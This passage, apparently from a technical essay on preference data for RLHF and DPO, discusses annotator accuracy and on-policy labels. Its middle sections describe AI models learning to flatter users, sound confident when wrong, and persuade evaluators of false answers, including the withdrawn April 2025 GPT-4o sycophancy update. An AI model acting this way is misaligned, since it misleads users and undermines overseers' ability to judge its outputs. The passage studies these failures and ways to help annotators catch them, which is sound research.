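That record is less impressive than it looks. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Most of the differences for Phi-2 and Pythia are no larger than that, which leaves Llama-3 and Zephyr to provide most of the evidence. The rule also compares responses only on average quality, not on variety, which is supposed to be what matters in the first stage. Fresh pairs can still fail in the second stage. With SLiC-HF, another contrastive loss, Llama-3's win rate rose to 28.9% after training on UltraFeedback, then fell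 to 12.7% after training on its own pairs, even though its responses had won 66% of the comparisons.

Other research on AI feedback also suggests that the source of the responses matters. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) attributes nearly all the improvement from the reinforcement learning step in AI feedback pipelines to a weak starting point. Developers often used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and the stronger GPT-4 to judge the outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4 demonstrations did better than the existing pipelines. A policy that has never been trained on good demonstrations may need those before it needs comparisons, whether fresh or old.

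### Reconciling the results

The "old" pairs in these experiments are very different. Tang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their starting policy on both responses in every pair, so their offline dataset was close to on-policy when training began and only later became outdated. UltraFeedback was unlike Zephyr's outputs from the start, but it contained responses Zephyr could learn from. Tang and colleagues' experiment therefore mainly shows the drawback of staying with the starting policy's outputs, while the Zephyr results show the benefit of learning from better models' responses.

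Much of the rest may depend on whether the policy can reach better responses by itself. In the length tasks, small improvements were enough, so the policy could find each one among its own samples. A weak chat model might answer a difficult question well only once in 50 attempts, so only about 4% of its pairs would contain a good answer. Pairs from stronger models would contrast a good answer with a worse one much more often. Once the policy often writes good answers, the useful comparisons are between its own responses.

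Responses from a much better policy barely helped in the DeepMind experiment, but Llama-3's responses helped Zephyr considerably after its first round. Zephyr may by then have been close enough to Llama-3 to learn from its responses, but neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two also differed in model, loss and task.

Results from 2026 add only a little. The on-policy DPO experiments by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and fresh pairs again did better. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses much newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research and also acts as the reward model, guided by written feedback from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Such feedback could make each expert judgement more informative than a single preference, but the experiment doesn't compare fresh and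 old pairs in DPO.

### Simulated labels and human ones

Almost all the labellers in these experiments were AI systems. In the online runs at DeepMind and the on-policy DPO runs by Tajwar and colleagues, a reward model trained on the old labels labelled the fresh pairs. The advantage of these runs therefore came from applying old judgements to new responses. A developer with a fixed set of human labels can do the same, at least until the reward model becomes unreliable.

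For the same reason, these runs can't show how much new human judgements would add. The two-round experiments are closer to human labelling, because they collect labels in large batches from a labeller outside the training loop. But that labeller, PairRM, applies one fixed standard and isn't affected by fatigue, and its errors on new responses may differ from people's. The missing experiment would train two copies of the same starting policy, one on human labels for its own responses and the other on an equal number of human labels for other models' responses, then ask people to compare the two models' outputs.

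Until then, the stage test is cheap enough to run with human annotators. About 400 independent comparisons between the policy's responses and those in the old dataset would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a policy like Zephyr before DPO from one like Llama-3. The developer could also train on the resulting labels, since each pair would include one response from the current policy.

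## Whether annotators can judge the new outputs

Comparing a policy's latest responses with older ones is useful only if annotators can tell which are better. Every way of collecting new labels depends on this ability, but fine-tuning can make responses harder to judge. They may become closer in quality, take longer to check, or appeal more to annotators' habits.

### Close calls

Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 14 weekly batches, and annotators found the choice harder as the models improved. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that reward models were less accurate on better responses.

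However, choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses loses little quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true scores differ by $\Delta$, annotators pick the worse response with probability $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the average loss in quality is $\Delta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. When $\Delta$ is 0.2, they choose wrongly 45% of the time, but the average loss is only 0.09. The average loss peaks at 0.28, when $\Delta$ is about 1.3 and they choose wrongly 22% of the time. With enough labels, a reward model can still learn the right probabilities for close pairs.

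*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators had marked the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". Leaving out closer pairs removes noise, but it also removes more of the data as the model improves, and the model still has to choose between such responses. Prompts and responses were also longer on average than for Llama 2, so annotators had more to read and check.

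### What agreement says about accuracy

Most studies measure how often annotators agree, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers in 2022 would therefore mean that each was right about 84% of the time.

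Agreement can be similar on much longer outputs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI systems, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and regulation than about the arts. With 71.4% agreement, the formula implies that each expert is right 83% of the time and a majority of three 92% of the time. A model trained on these labels could therefore predict the majority's choice more often than two experts agree, although the researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for such a model.

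This conversion assumes that one response is better and that annotators make independent mistakes. Two experts who both believe a polished but false report will agree and be wrong. Few studies appear to have directly measured annotators' accuracy on outputs from the strongest recent models, so it is hard to say whether accuracy has fallen.

The evidence on annotator agreement doesn't show a steady decline either. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Agreement was highest on two baselines, random replies and GPT-4 rephrasings, and was similar across the other models.

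Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of pairs when the models were close in quality and on 51% when they were far apart. This is some evidence against the idea that the choice of annotators matters more when models are closer in quality. But two models of similar overall quality can still give one good answer and one bad one. The percentages also include many pairs on which annotators within a group disagreed, and that noise could hide a modest trend.

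### Summaries that annotators could check quickly

Ziegler and colleagues' summariser shows how labels on current outputs can still be misleading. When the researchers checked a sample of the labels after collecting them, they found considerable disagreement. Annotators chose the best of four outputs, so random choices would agree 25% of the time:

| Who made the two choices | Positive sentiment | Reddit summaries |
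|---|---:|---:|
| Two hired labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a hired labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% for researchers and labellers, but its detailed results assign those figures to pairs of labellers. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which would make sense if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't. But the gap is small for a sample of 100 questions, and all the outputs came from the original model, so we can't tell from these figures whether agreement fell during training.

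The clearest sign of a different standard was the labellers' preference for a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. They preferred it to human-written summaries in 97% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles. They also preferred it, by smaller margins, to the trained model, which had itself learned to copy whole sentences.

Copying helped keep summaries accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries to be accurate, compared with 6 from each for the original model. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied openings to summaries that people had written. They may have found copies quick to check. The researchers concluded that labellers were judging a different quality from the one the researchers intended, and that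 collecting labels continuously had made this harder to notice. Collecting more labels from the same people on newer outputs would have rewarded copying again.

### Confident answers

Annotators also respond to tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers themselves then checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies with the prompt, and missed more of them in assertive answers.

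In a separate test, the researchers showed annotators responses written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these as less factual, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of details.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

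A habit that helps annotators judge the source policy's outputs can become less useful as the policy changes. Suppose annotators always pick the more confident of two answers, and in the source policy's outputs that answer is right 70% of the time. The labels are then 70% correct, and the policy learns from them to sound confident. RLHF can thus make wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them. Once the policy sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, confidence no longer predicts accuracy, and the same annotators do no better than chance.

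### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as how truthful a response is and whether it matches the user's beliefs. They then used these descriptions to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although any one feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

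They also tested false answers optimised to be convincing. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and selected the best with a preference model. By the best-of-$n$ formula, this selection can move the outputs up to 7.3 nats, which is within the range of ordinary fine-tuning. Crowdworkers then compared the selected answer with a truthful one that explained the user's mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the false answer 45% of the time.

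The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to prefer responses that confirmed them. Lambert mentions a proposal to avoid sycophancy by having one person write the prompt and another label the responses. This experiment suggests that separating the roles would not be enough when the false answer is persuasive and annotators, like these crowdworkers, can't look anything up.

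More recent work finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to rate how far responses agreed with claims made by users in three datasets. The last column takes only false claims about moral or personal matters, and shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

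| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference on false moral or personal claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such labels can be correct and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. That would be a coverage problem, which new labels on responses to mistaken users could fix. The Chatbot Arena result looks more like misjudgement, because people there often preferred agreement with false claims. None of these datasets tracks one policy's outputs through training, so they don't show whether the bias grows.

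### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company thought this signal, together with changes to memory and the use of newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The published account doesn't report separate tests of each change's contribution.

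Users had also tried the updated model in small A/B tests before its release and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

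The A/B tests are the most relevant part for preference labels because users were judging the new model's own outputs, so outdated data can't explain their approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An agreeable answer can please someone immediately but do harm that appears only after many conversations. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses as better and became more certain of their attitudes after reading them.

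### Why reweighting can't correct a wrong label

Importance weights change how much a label counts but not which response it favours. Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers, and a fraction $q$ of them choose the first. With a weight of $w$, that pair contributes

$$w\left[-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

to the loss, where $\Delta$ is now the reward model's score difference. The minimum is at $\sigma(\Delta)=q$ for any positive $w$. If 70% of annotators choose a confident false answer, a flexible reward model scores it 0.85 higher than the true one, however the developer weights the pair. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the false answer's odds by about 4,800.

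Correct importance weights can increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose annotators are right on 85% of easy pairs and 40% of misleading ones. Misleading pairs make up 10% of the source policy's outputs but 60% of the current policy's. About 81% of the labels are right before weighting, compared with 58% after. The weights are still correct, because the same annotators would also be right 58% of the time if they labeled the current policy's outputs.

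Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a different kind of reweighting that balances the data by whether users' claims are valid. This can stop a reward model from learning mostly from cases where agreement was appropriate. But someone first has to work out which claims are valid, and reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels.

### Helping annotators judge

Asking more people works well against independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 83% of the time, a majority of five is right 96% of the time. But if a persuasive answer reduces each person's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time.

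Experts often give different labels from crowdworkers, though not necessarily better ones. On the MultiPref pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, Jha found that the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on half the pairs. The labels from three AI judges matched the crowdworkers' labels more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge will substitute for an expert.

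Extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's contractors to review code containing bugs that other contractors had inserted. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per task, yet they caught substantially fewer bugs than AI critics. The researchers blamed short reviews first, then gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They didn't compare longer reviews with shorter ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how much extra time helps.

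Reference material helps more directly. Contractors who compared critiques agreed with each other more when they could see a description of the known bug. Nobody has such a description in ordinary labelling, but developers could give annotators sources, test results or a worked solution. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe a fault instead of picking the best summary, since two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still accept that both are real.

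AI-written critiques have the strongest results so far. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find errors in code, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors and over 80% of the time on inserted bugs. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, but contractors working with it invented fewer than it did alone and caught a similar number of real ones. They also wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors.

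McAleese and colleagues evaluated critiques, not preference labels or the policies trained on them. Their critic model also learned from contractors' ratings, so it may miss some of the same problems they do, and it could become outdated as the model it reviews changes.

Inserted errors could also show whether annotators are becoming less accurate. A developer could add known mistakes to some of the latest policy's responses and mix these with the real work. The test responses would need replacing each time the policy changes, so that annotators can't recognise them by their style. About 300 independent tests on each of two policies would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. In OpenAI's data, inserted bugs were harder to find than natural ones, so the test would be better for tracking changes than for estimating annotators' error rate on ordinary outputs.
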